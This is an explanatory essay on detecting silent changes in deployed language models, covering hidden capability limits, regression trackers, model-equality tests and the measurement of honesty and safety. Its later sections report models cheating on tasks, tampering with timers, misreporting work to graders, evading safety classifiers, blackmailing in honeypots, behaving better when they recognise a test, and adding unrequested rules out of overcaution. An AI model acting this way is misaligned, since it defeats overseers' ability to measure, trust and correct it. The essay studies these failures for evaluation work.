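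The number of complaints also grows with the number of customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. Complaints could have tripled over those months even if each customer was as satisfied as before.

People's standards and habits change as well. Some users in the Hacker News thread suspected that a new model's novelty wears off and they come to expect more. Success also encourages people to attempt harder work, as it did the engineer who ran many more sessions after a productive February. Few users can check their impressions, because Claude Code deletes old session logs by default. The engineer pointed out that anyone without a backup must rely on memory.

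Agreement among users is weaker evidence than it appears, since they read each other's posts. One person in the Codex thread was "glad I'm not the only one", and a Claude user recognised his own experience only after reading the list of phrases from the engineer's script. Posts by people who have just read a viral accusation are not independent observations, though shared complaints do help people with a real problem find each other.

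A user report deserves more weight when it describes something a disappointed user is unlikely to have imagined, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A transcript also helps, because it lets an engineer see what happened on each turn. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples made the 2026 diagnosis possible. Users' theories about quantised models or scarce hardware helped less, because users see the answers but not the system that produced them.

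Customers whom a suspected change could not have affected are a useful control group. During the 2026 complaints, one Hacker News user described the same decline in a different scaffold, and another had seen it through GitHub's Copilot. None of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem applied to them, so either there was another cause or they were mistaken. The rate of complaints in such a group would help show how many complaints to expect when nothing is wrong. In 2025, the equivalent comparison would have been between Claude Code users and Vertex customers.

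### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 seven weeks after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models. The system card, which Willison quoted on 10 June 2026, announced measures to make the model less effective for work on developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development.

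The model would not refuse such a request or tell the user that a limit applied. According to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), the methods included altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) and applying small sets of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

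*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within two days, in a statement to Wired that Willison reproduced, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible, though it did not promise to remove them.

The episode limits what users can conclude from Anthropic's assurances. In September 2025 the company ruled out reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and limits imposed for safety reasons don't contradict that. Its broader statement of April 2026 no longer held by the end of June. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the policy had caused it.

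No general benchmark could have detected the effect of the limits either. If the limits lowered scores by 50 points on 0.03% of requests, the average would fall by 0.015 points, and detecting that would take about 70 million tasks at a 20% flip rate. A suspected decline in one kind of work therefore has to be tested on that kind of work. Here, a few dozen tasks on training pipelines would be enough, if the tester had an unrestricted version to compare with.

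### The sabotage accusation of November 2026

That history made a later accusation easier to believe. In late November, users claimed in viral posts that Claude was deliberately spoiling their projects. *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. Anthropic denied having trained Claude to do this but admitted the hidden limits of June (*Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects*, MadRobot, 2026). It attributed some of the reports to overcaution in the model (*Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, Levytam, 2026).

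The fullest account of the individual claims is Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), a sardonic article that a Claude model wrote, so it needs some caution. It reports that Jake Kozloski, a startup founder, posted logs of Claude working on a model of physical attraction. He said that Claude had, without telling him, added a rule to ignore users' preferences about skin tone. If the logs are accurate, he had good reason to object, because he did not get what he had asked for. But the logs fit Anthropic's explanation of overcaution at least as well as they fit a plan to damage his work.

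Other users relied on Claude's own admissions. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that "asking a model doesn't prove anything", since it will nearly always apologise, even for a good decision. The same objection applies to the April log analysis, which ends with an appeal written by Claude to restore its ability to think. A model cannot observe the servers, settings or training decisions behind its answers, so the appeal adds no evidence beyond the logs.

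Anthropic's reply was consistent with a real difference between versions. According to Barlark, the company acknowledged that it had limited Fable 5.2's progress in the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. Its spokesman Edwin Arbus said that this affects capability but does not silently sabotage work. A researcher who found Fable 5.2 disappointing at such tasks might therefore be right, even if the cause was not sabotage.

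Telling a limited skill from deliberate underperformance on AI research takes a controlled comparison. A tester could give Claude the same programming problem in two settings, such as a language model's training code and a weather simulation, and have graders score the answers without knowing which was which. If the problems are equivalent, a limited skill should lower both scores, while deliberate underperformance should lower only the score on the training code. Running an earlier version of Claude on the same problems would show whether the gap was new.

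## Tracking a deployed model for unannounced change

Customers who suspect that a model has declined usually have no earlier measurement to compare it with. A tracker provides one by running a fixed set of tasks through the public product every day and using early results as the baseline. The tester decides in advance how far a later score must fall to raise an alarm.

MarginLab, which has no ties to the leading developers, runs a public tracker of this kind for Claude Code. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. Every day MarginLab tests the latest release of Claude Code, with Anthropic's best available model, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker therefore tests what a customer would get that day, and a drop can come from the scaffold, the serving stack or the weights.

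Broken and memorised tasks are unlikely to create a false drop here, but they make the tracker less sensitive. For example, a degraded model may still recall a memorised answer.

### The alert of January 2026

In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop in pass rate. The 30-day rate was 54% on 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. At 50 runs a day, 655 runs is about 13 days of data, less than half of the 30-day window.

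If the baseline were known exactly, only the new score would have a chance error:

SE = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) = 1.9 points

If the baseline were exact, the 4-point drop would be about 2.1 standard errors, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, below the usual 5% threshold. But the baseline is also an estimate. If it came from an equally large sample, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the drop is about 1.5 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.14, above the threshold.

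Frontpage reproduces the Hacker News thread about the alert, in which a commenter made the same objection. The commenter said MarginLab appeared to check whether the new score fell outside an interval around the old one, when it should have calculated an interval for the difference between them. Another commenter asked whether 8 January, where the graph began, had been an unusually good day. A lucky high at the start would make later scores look like a decline, but the graph may have begun there because that was when MarginLab started testing.

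The error in the baseline matters more as the window gets longer. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change that the tracker later required for significance: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. Accounting for the error in a baseline of 655 runs would barely raise the 50-run threshold, because a single day's score is already so noisy, but it would double the 1,400-run threshold to about 4.6 points.

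### The same tasks every day

The 655 runs are about 13 attempts at each of the same 50 tasks, so the standard error differs from the one in these calculations, which assume that the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success.

Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 18 with probability 0.5. Its average is 58%, but only those 18 tasks add noise from run to run. The average of p(1 − p) over the 50 tasks is 0.09, so the standard error for 655 runs is √(0.09/655), or 1.2 points instead of 1.9. With an equally large baseline, the 4-point drop is 2.4 standard errors. Repeating the same tasks strengthens the evidence for the same reason that a paired comparison does.

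However, that is evidence only about those 50 tasks. If the effect of a change varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of 50 tasks would add a standard error of 2.1 points. As evidence about programming tasks in general, the drop would again be about 1.5 standard errors.

Runs on the same day may also share a problem. A SWE-bench co-author wrote in the thread that overloaded servers could shift the score, which would affect many of a day's 50 runs together. MarginLab could allow for this by dividing the standard deviation of the daily scores by the square root of the number of days. The result reflects both the repeated tasks and any problems shared by a day's runs. In the invented example, daily scores would vary by about 4.2 points if all days were alike, so a wider spread would show that something else was affecting them.

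Commenters disagreed about whether an overload should count. It should if the product silently returns worse answers when busy, since customers get those answers too. If the product instead shows an error message asking the user to try again, a tracker can record that failure separately.

The SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would be 30 to 60 times MarginLab's number of runs, but it would reduce both the error from the choice of tasks and the noise between runs. Testing at several times of day could also show whether quality falls when demand is high.

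### What Anthropic found that week

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the thread that Anthropic had found a fault in the harness that was introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. He later added that the team had created new evaluations to catch this specific fault. He did not say what the fault was or how much it had affected performance.

The fault probably doesn't explain the whole alert. Even if it affected three full days of testing, that would be only 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the score on those runs by about 17 points, to roughly 41%. A drop that large would usually have crossed the tracker's single-day threshold. A smaller fault combined with ordinary bad luck is at least as plausible.

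A normal reading is also limited evidence that nothing has changed. The tracker showed no problem in spring 2026 while users were complaining about Claude Code, but it could not have triggered the fault that Anthropic later found in sessions resumed after being idle for an hour.

Two additions would make an alarm easier to interpret. MarginLab could run an older, fixed release of Claude Code beside the latest one. If only the latest release got worse, the cause would probably be in the program that customers install. MarginLab could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware with the same tasks and graders. If that model's score fell too, the fault would be in MarginLab's setup.

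A provider could also recognise tasks that arrive every day and give them better service. Nobody in the thread had evidence that Anthropic did this. Sending the tasks from several ordinary accounts would make them harder to recognise, and would average over any experiments the provider runs on some users.

### Thirty chances of a false alarm

A tracker tests for change repeatedly, so false alarms become more likely. At the 5% significance level, a single test of an unchanged product has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing rolling 30-day averages lowers this figure because consecutive averages share most of their data, but it remains well above 5%.

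The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 30 gives 0.17% for each test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month to at most 5%. To trigger an alarm, a day's score must then be about 3.1 standard errors from the baseline instead of 1.96. With 50 runs and a baseline of 58%, the required drop grows from about 14 points to 22. This threshold is suitable for catching sudden breakdowns, but it rarely detects a moderate decline that lasts for weeks.

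A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a lasting decline because it adds up small shortfalls. Each day the tester subtracts the score from the baseline, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − score − allowance)

The usual allowance is half the drop one wants to detect. For a drop of 7 points, which is one standard error of a daily score, the allowance is 3.5. The tester raises an alarm when the total exceeds 28 points, or four standard errors. Here are eight invented days with a baseline of 58%:

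| Day | Score | 58 − score − 3.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 62% | −7.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 48% | +6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 52% | +2.5 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 46% | +8.5 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 50% | +4.5 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 46% | +8.5 | 30.5 |

No single day falls 14 points below the baseline, so a daily test at the 5% level would not have raised an alarm. The chart raises one on day 8, the fifth day of the decline.

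If daily scores follow a normal distribution, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 340 days on average. The chart detects a real 7-point drop after about 8 days and a 4-point drop after about three weeks. It depends heavily on an accurate baseline, and a baseline from 655 runs could easily be off by 2 points. If the true rate is 56% and the tester believes it is 58%, false alarms occur about every two months.

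The third remedy is a sequential test that stays valid whenever the tester chooses to look or stop. The tester picks a degraded success rate in advance, say 50%, and starts with a score of 1. After each success, the tester multiplies the score by 0.50/0.58, and after each failure by 0.50/0.42. If the true rate is still 58%, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times anyone checks it. (With a fixed set of tasks of varying difficulty, the guarantee holds if the tester checks only after complete days.)

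For the January figures, about 354 successes and 301 failures, the product is 0.9, which is no evidence of a drop to 50%. A degraded rate of 54%, chosen after seeing the data to make the product as large as possible, gives only about 8. So the alert would not have met this standard at that point, even if we treat the baseline as exact.

### Testing whether the answers changed

A pass rate reduces each long answer to a yes or no. Tests that compare the text of the answers can reveal a change with far fewer requests, and they don't need a grader. Researchers developed these tests mainly to check whether a company that serves somebody else's model is running the model it advertises.

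Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a service and from a trusted reference. They then measure how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, two answers from different sources should be as similar, on average, as two from one source. The distance between the sources is

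similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

If answers match at 30% of positions within each source and 25% between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.10. To see whether chance could produce a distance this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. When a model had been lightly fine-tuned on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to match the area where the model changed.

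Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed and all of Together's passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and that nobody shared the work with any of the providers before publication.

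A customer can also use this method to track a closed model, with the same service at an earlier date as the reference. The customer only has to save a few hundred answers while satisfied with the product.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model, then ranks all 101 answers by how predictable their words are to that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Its ranks over 100 prompts should therefore be spread evenly, and a statistical test checks whether they are. A dishonest provider has little chance of spotting the audit because each prompt is an ordinary user question sent once.

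Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. The averages for three models with 4-bit weights were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, each higher than the older test's. For 8-bit weights they were only 0.05 to 0.13, so a provider could probably switch to 8-bit weights unnoticed. The method also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT.

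The newer test is less sensitive to trivial differences in format, though. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the older test flagged it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the older test flagged the service 21% of the time.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about facts at the edge of their knowledge, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. A model often repeats the same answer to such a question, even a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The tester keeps the questions that the reference model answers consistently and asks it those questions again to measure how often its answers change. The tester then flags a service if its answers differ from the reference model's significantly more often than that.

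The reference version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of 224 questions. Allowing for chance, its true rate of inconsistency could be as high as about 4.4%. One reseller's version disagreed with the reference on 5.4% of questions, which is close enough to pass, while another's failed because it disagreed on 43.8%.

The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials or in another 28 with newer questions, which together rule out a false alarm rate above about 7%. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, since a stronger model gives many of the same correct answers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has prepared the questions.

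Fang and colleagues designed the method to ignore differences in system prompts, temperature and other settings. When they varied these without changing the model, the method raised no alarms in 30 trials, while Gao and colleagues' test raised 29. The older test is partly meant to detect such differences, because changing the temperature changes the distribution of answers. The right test depends on what kind of change the tester suspects. Questions about obscure facts can show that a different model is answering, but they would probably have missed the changes to Claude Code's effort setting and memory, which didn't alter the model's weights.

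### A change is not yet a regression

None of these tests shows whether the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of services gave very differently worded answers but were almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways. Fixing a bug or switching to a better model would also change the distribution of answers.

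An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 resellers' services, six of them offering Claude models, but wrote that finding out why would take independent evidence. It makes sense to use such a test as an inexpensive daily check. When it raises an alarm, the tester can run a larger set of graded tasks and compare the results with stored ones.

A model's behaviour might change even when the provider has altered nothing. In December 2023, users who thought ChatGPT had become lazy suggested that it was responding to the date, having learned from its training data that people do less work in winter. One tester reported that GPT-4 wrote shorter answers with a December date in the prompt than with a May date. Another tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference, so the claim remains unconfirmed. It was easy to test, because anyone could change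 only the date in the prompt. But a shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, so even a successful replication would not have shown that GPT-4 did poorer work in December.

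## Honesty, safety and other behavioural properties

Trends in honesty, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are harder to establish than trends in skill, partly because they depend on how each behaviour is defined. For example, whether GPT-4 was lazier in December depends on what counts as lazy. There is often no answer key, the evaluator chooses the situations, and the grader is usually another language model. The worst behaviour may also be too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch.

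### Choosing what to count

Without an answer key, the tester has to define good behaviour, and if the definition is one-sided, a model can pass by always responding the same way. For example, a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models comply with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating a question about bombs into Spanish. OpenAI's safety report, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), lists compliance rates of 84% for o3 and 86% for the older o1.

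A model's average score can stay the same while particular kinds of behaviour change. On a harder set of harmful requests, o1 and o3 both stayed within OpenAI's rules 92% of the time. But o3 did worse than o1 on threatening hate speech (82% versus 91%) and better on instructions for self-harm (100% versus 85%). Whether o3 is an improvement over o1 overall depends on how much weight each kind of harm deserves.

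The choice of test situations can affect the results more than the difference between versions does. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, which asked it to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. In some of these, o3 tampered with the timer. A suite with more tasks of that kind would produce a higher rate for the same model. Even a name can change the rate. In a staged scenario in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

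Evaluators often collect prompts on which an earlier model failed. For example, OpenAI's test for bias based on users' names has over 600 prompts that drew the most biased answers from GPT-4o mini. Comparing versions on such prompts puts the earlier model at a disadvantage. Some of its failures happened by chance, so GPT-4o mini would probably look less biased on a second run. Collecting new answers from the earlier model corrects for chance, but the prompts still concentrate on that model's weaknesses.

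### When the grader changes

Suppose two versions both lie in 10% of their answers. The tester grades the first with a model that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. The tester grades the second, released later, with a better model that also catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags only 1% of honest answers.

| | First version, old grader | Second version, new grader |
|---|---|---|
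| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Lies caught | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Honest answers wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 9.9% |

The reported rate falls by more than a quarter, although the second version lies exactly as often as the first. If s is the share of real cases that the grader catches, f the share of clean answers it wrongly flags and r the true rate, then

reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

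and solving for r gives

r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

This is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10% for the first version and (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 10% for the second.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of s and f, which come from hand-labelled answers. If the tester estimates the 5% from 200 honest answers, its standard error is about 1.5 points, which alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 1.6 points. For rare behaviour, false flags outnumber the real cases. With the better grader, a fall in the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would lower the reported rate only from 1.18% to 1.09%.

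A simpler remedy is to regrade the old version's stored transcripts with the new grader. In the example, both versions would then score 9.9%.

Regrading removes the difference only if the grader makes the same errors on both versions. A newer version may be better at concealing what it has done. If the grader catches 90% of the old version's lies but only 60% of the new one's, the reported rate falls from 9.9% to 6.9% with no change in honesty. So the tester has to check a sample from each version by hand, though the tester can be misled too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked through runs in which a grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

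The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took more care than most with its automated monitor for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. But comparing two lower bounds is not enough to tell which version cheats more. If the monitor finds cheating in 3% of one version's runs and 2% of another's, the second may still cheat more often, because the monitor may miss more of its cheating.

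### Rare misconduct

Even with a perfect grader, rare behaviour is hard to measure because a test produces so few cases. If a version misbehaves with probability r on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no cases in N trials is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/N, the highest rate that remains plausible when no cases are seen. A version with no cases in 1,000 trials could therefore still misbehave about 0.3% of the time.

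Comparing two low rates takes far more trials. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a change from rate r₁ to rate r₂, each version needs about

N = 7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

trials. To show a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, that is about 23,500 per version, which would produce about 47 cases for the old version and 23 or 24 for the new one. With 1,000 trials each, the tester would expect two cases and one. The improved version would then show more cases than the old one about 18% of the time. Running both versions on the same prompts hardly helps unless the same prompts set off both.

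Score gaps in small system card categories can also be due to chance. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93% on refusing extremist propaganda while o1 scored 100%, but the category had only 30 prompts, so the gap was two answers. The exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5.

Low rates of harmful answers still matter when many people use a model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If one user in 100,000 received a seriously harmful answer each week, that would be 5,000 people.

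Real use supplies many more trials than a test can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports what the company found when it monitored use by its own staff. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and on very rare occasions it launched other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

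OpenAI simulated real use on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for severe misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of flags. If each version did the same tasks, a difference of 10 flags against 20 could well be chance (p = 0.10), but 50 against 100 would be very unlikely to be.

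Evaluators can instead make misconduct more common by staging a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. A few hundred trials may then be enough. But the result describes how the model behaves when tempted in invented scenarios, and it can't be converted into a rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

### More claims and more errors: o3 on PersonQA

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, its internal test of questions about people. This looked like a clear regression in honesty. The last column shows the share of answers left after subtracting the two published figures, presumably mostly those in which the model declined to give a definite answer.

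| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Willison (2025) could find no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. But the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be almost three standard errors even with only 100 questions.

OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. Consistent with this, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did, with correct answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. Among the questions each model answered, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 64%. This drop does not establish that o3 had less knowledge, because the extra questions were probably those on which o1 was least confident.

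But o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 had answered correctly, and the totals can't rule that out. Results for each question would show whether it did. Evaluators could also compare the models' knowledge by telling both to answer every question, and separately measure how well each recognises when to decline. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

Whether o3 or o1 is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model gains one point for each correct answer and loses k points for each wrong one, o3 averages 0.59 − 0.33k and o1 averages 0.47 − 0.16k, so they are equal when k is about 0.7. o3 is therefore the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, while o1 is better if a false statement about a person does as much harm as a true one does good (k = 1).

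OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Correct answers rose from 47% to 49% and hallucinations from 44% to 51%. The change was smaller than on PersonQA, but the ratio of additional errors to additional correct answers was higher, at more than three to one.

Anthropic reported the same trade-off in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A tester would have called this a regression if they published only the hallucination rate, or progress if they published only the number of correct answers.

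### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In the same month as the PersonQA results, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

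OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, and the company decided to rely on the positive test results.

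A/B tests are poor at detecting sycophancy because they partly measure approval, which flattery tends to increase. OpenAI's update made this problem worse by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well in those tests. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

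A direct way to measure sycophancy is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the answer shifts towards that opinion. OpenAI did not report this rate for either version, so its account shows that users and staff noticed a change but not how large it was. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

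Tests for sycophancy, like tests for refusals, need to be paired with tests for the opposite fault. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or lecture the user too much.

### Training towards a misconduct test

The GPT-4o tests missed a fault, but tests can also show an improvement that hardly extends beyond them. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced such an improvement in Claude Sonnet 4, using three honeypot scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have recognised it from its training data.

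The researchers then generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. They compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice.

| Additional training | Size | Misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots | 30 million tokens | 15% |
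| Similar honeypots, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots. But in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behaviour, training on similar honeypots did not reduce misconduct, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

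Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. Someone who compared Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail test would have seen the problem almost disappear and overestimated how much safer the new version was.

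As with programming benchmarks, a tester can detect this kind of practice only with a test that differs in form, so new blackmail stories would not be enough. Even a varied audit covers a limited number of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail research, reports four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

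### Models that recognise a test

A newer model may also behave better in tests because it detects them more often. Suppose that two versions never misbehave in tests they detect, but misbehave in 10% of the tests they mistake for real use. If the old version detects 20% of the tests and the new one detects 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8% and 4%, even though they would misbehave equally often in real use.

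The experiment by peralice comes close to measuring this effect. Peralice placed two versions of Claude Fable in an environment that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% cheated | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
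| Difference between versions | −23 points | −46 points | |

Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, so the improvement on this task was real, but it looked twice as large when the model knew about the test. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. The model may also have read the line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which is slightly different from behaving well because somebody is watching.

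The easiest way for developers to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 made significantly more such remarks than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. These counts depend on how a model expresses itself. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to new ways of phrasing them.

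The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its output, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigating model used tools that examine this activity to review each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice.

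cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this level:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The shares do allow a rough calculation. If awareness prevented all misconduct in the affected transcripts, a rise from 32% to 43% would reduce the transcripts in which misconduct could occur from 68% to 57%. The measured rate would fall by about 16% with no real improvement. A much larger fall would need another explanation, unless the newer model mostly recognises the very scenarios that would have tempted it or the tools miss much of the awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the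 possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

A better method is to suppress the model's internal signals of awareness that it is being tested, then run the audit again. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other results hardly changed. This method directly estimates how awareness affects behaviour, and testers could repeat it on both versions to see how much of an apparent improvement depends on awareness. Suppression could have side effects, so testers would also need a control in which they suppress something unrelated.

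Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark remarked on being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still acted covertly and hid its abilities to avoid losing its deployment.

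Developers also can't easily train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues removed the training examples that showed this awareness, but awareness still rose during a short training run.

### Old and new models in the same system card

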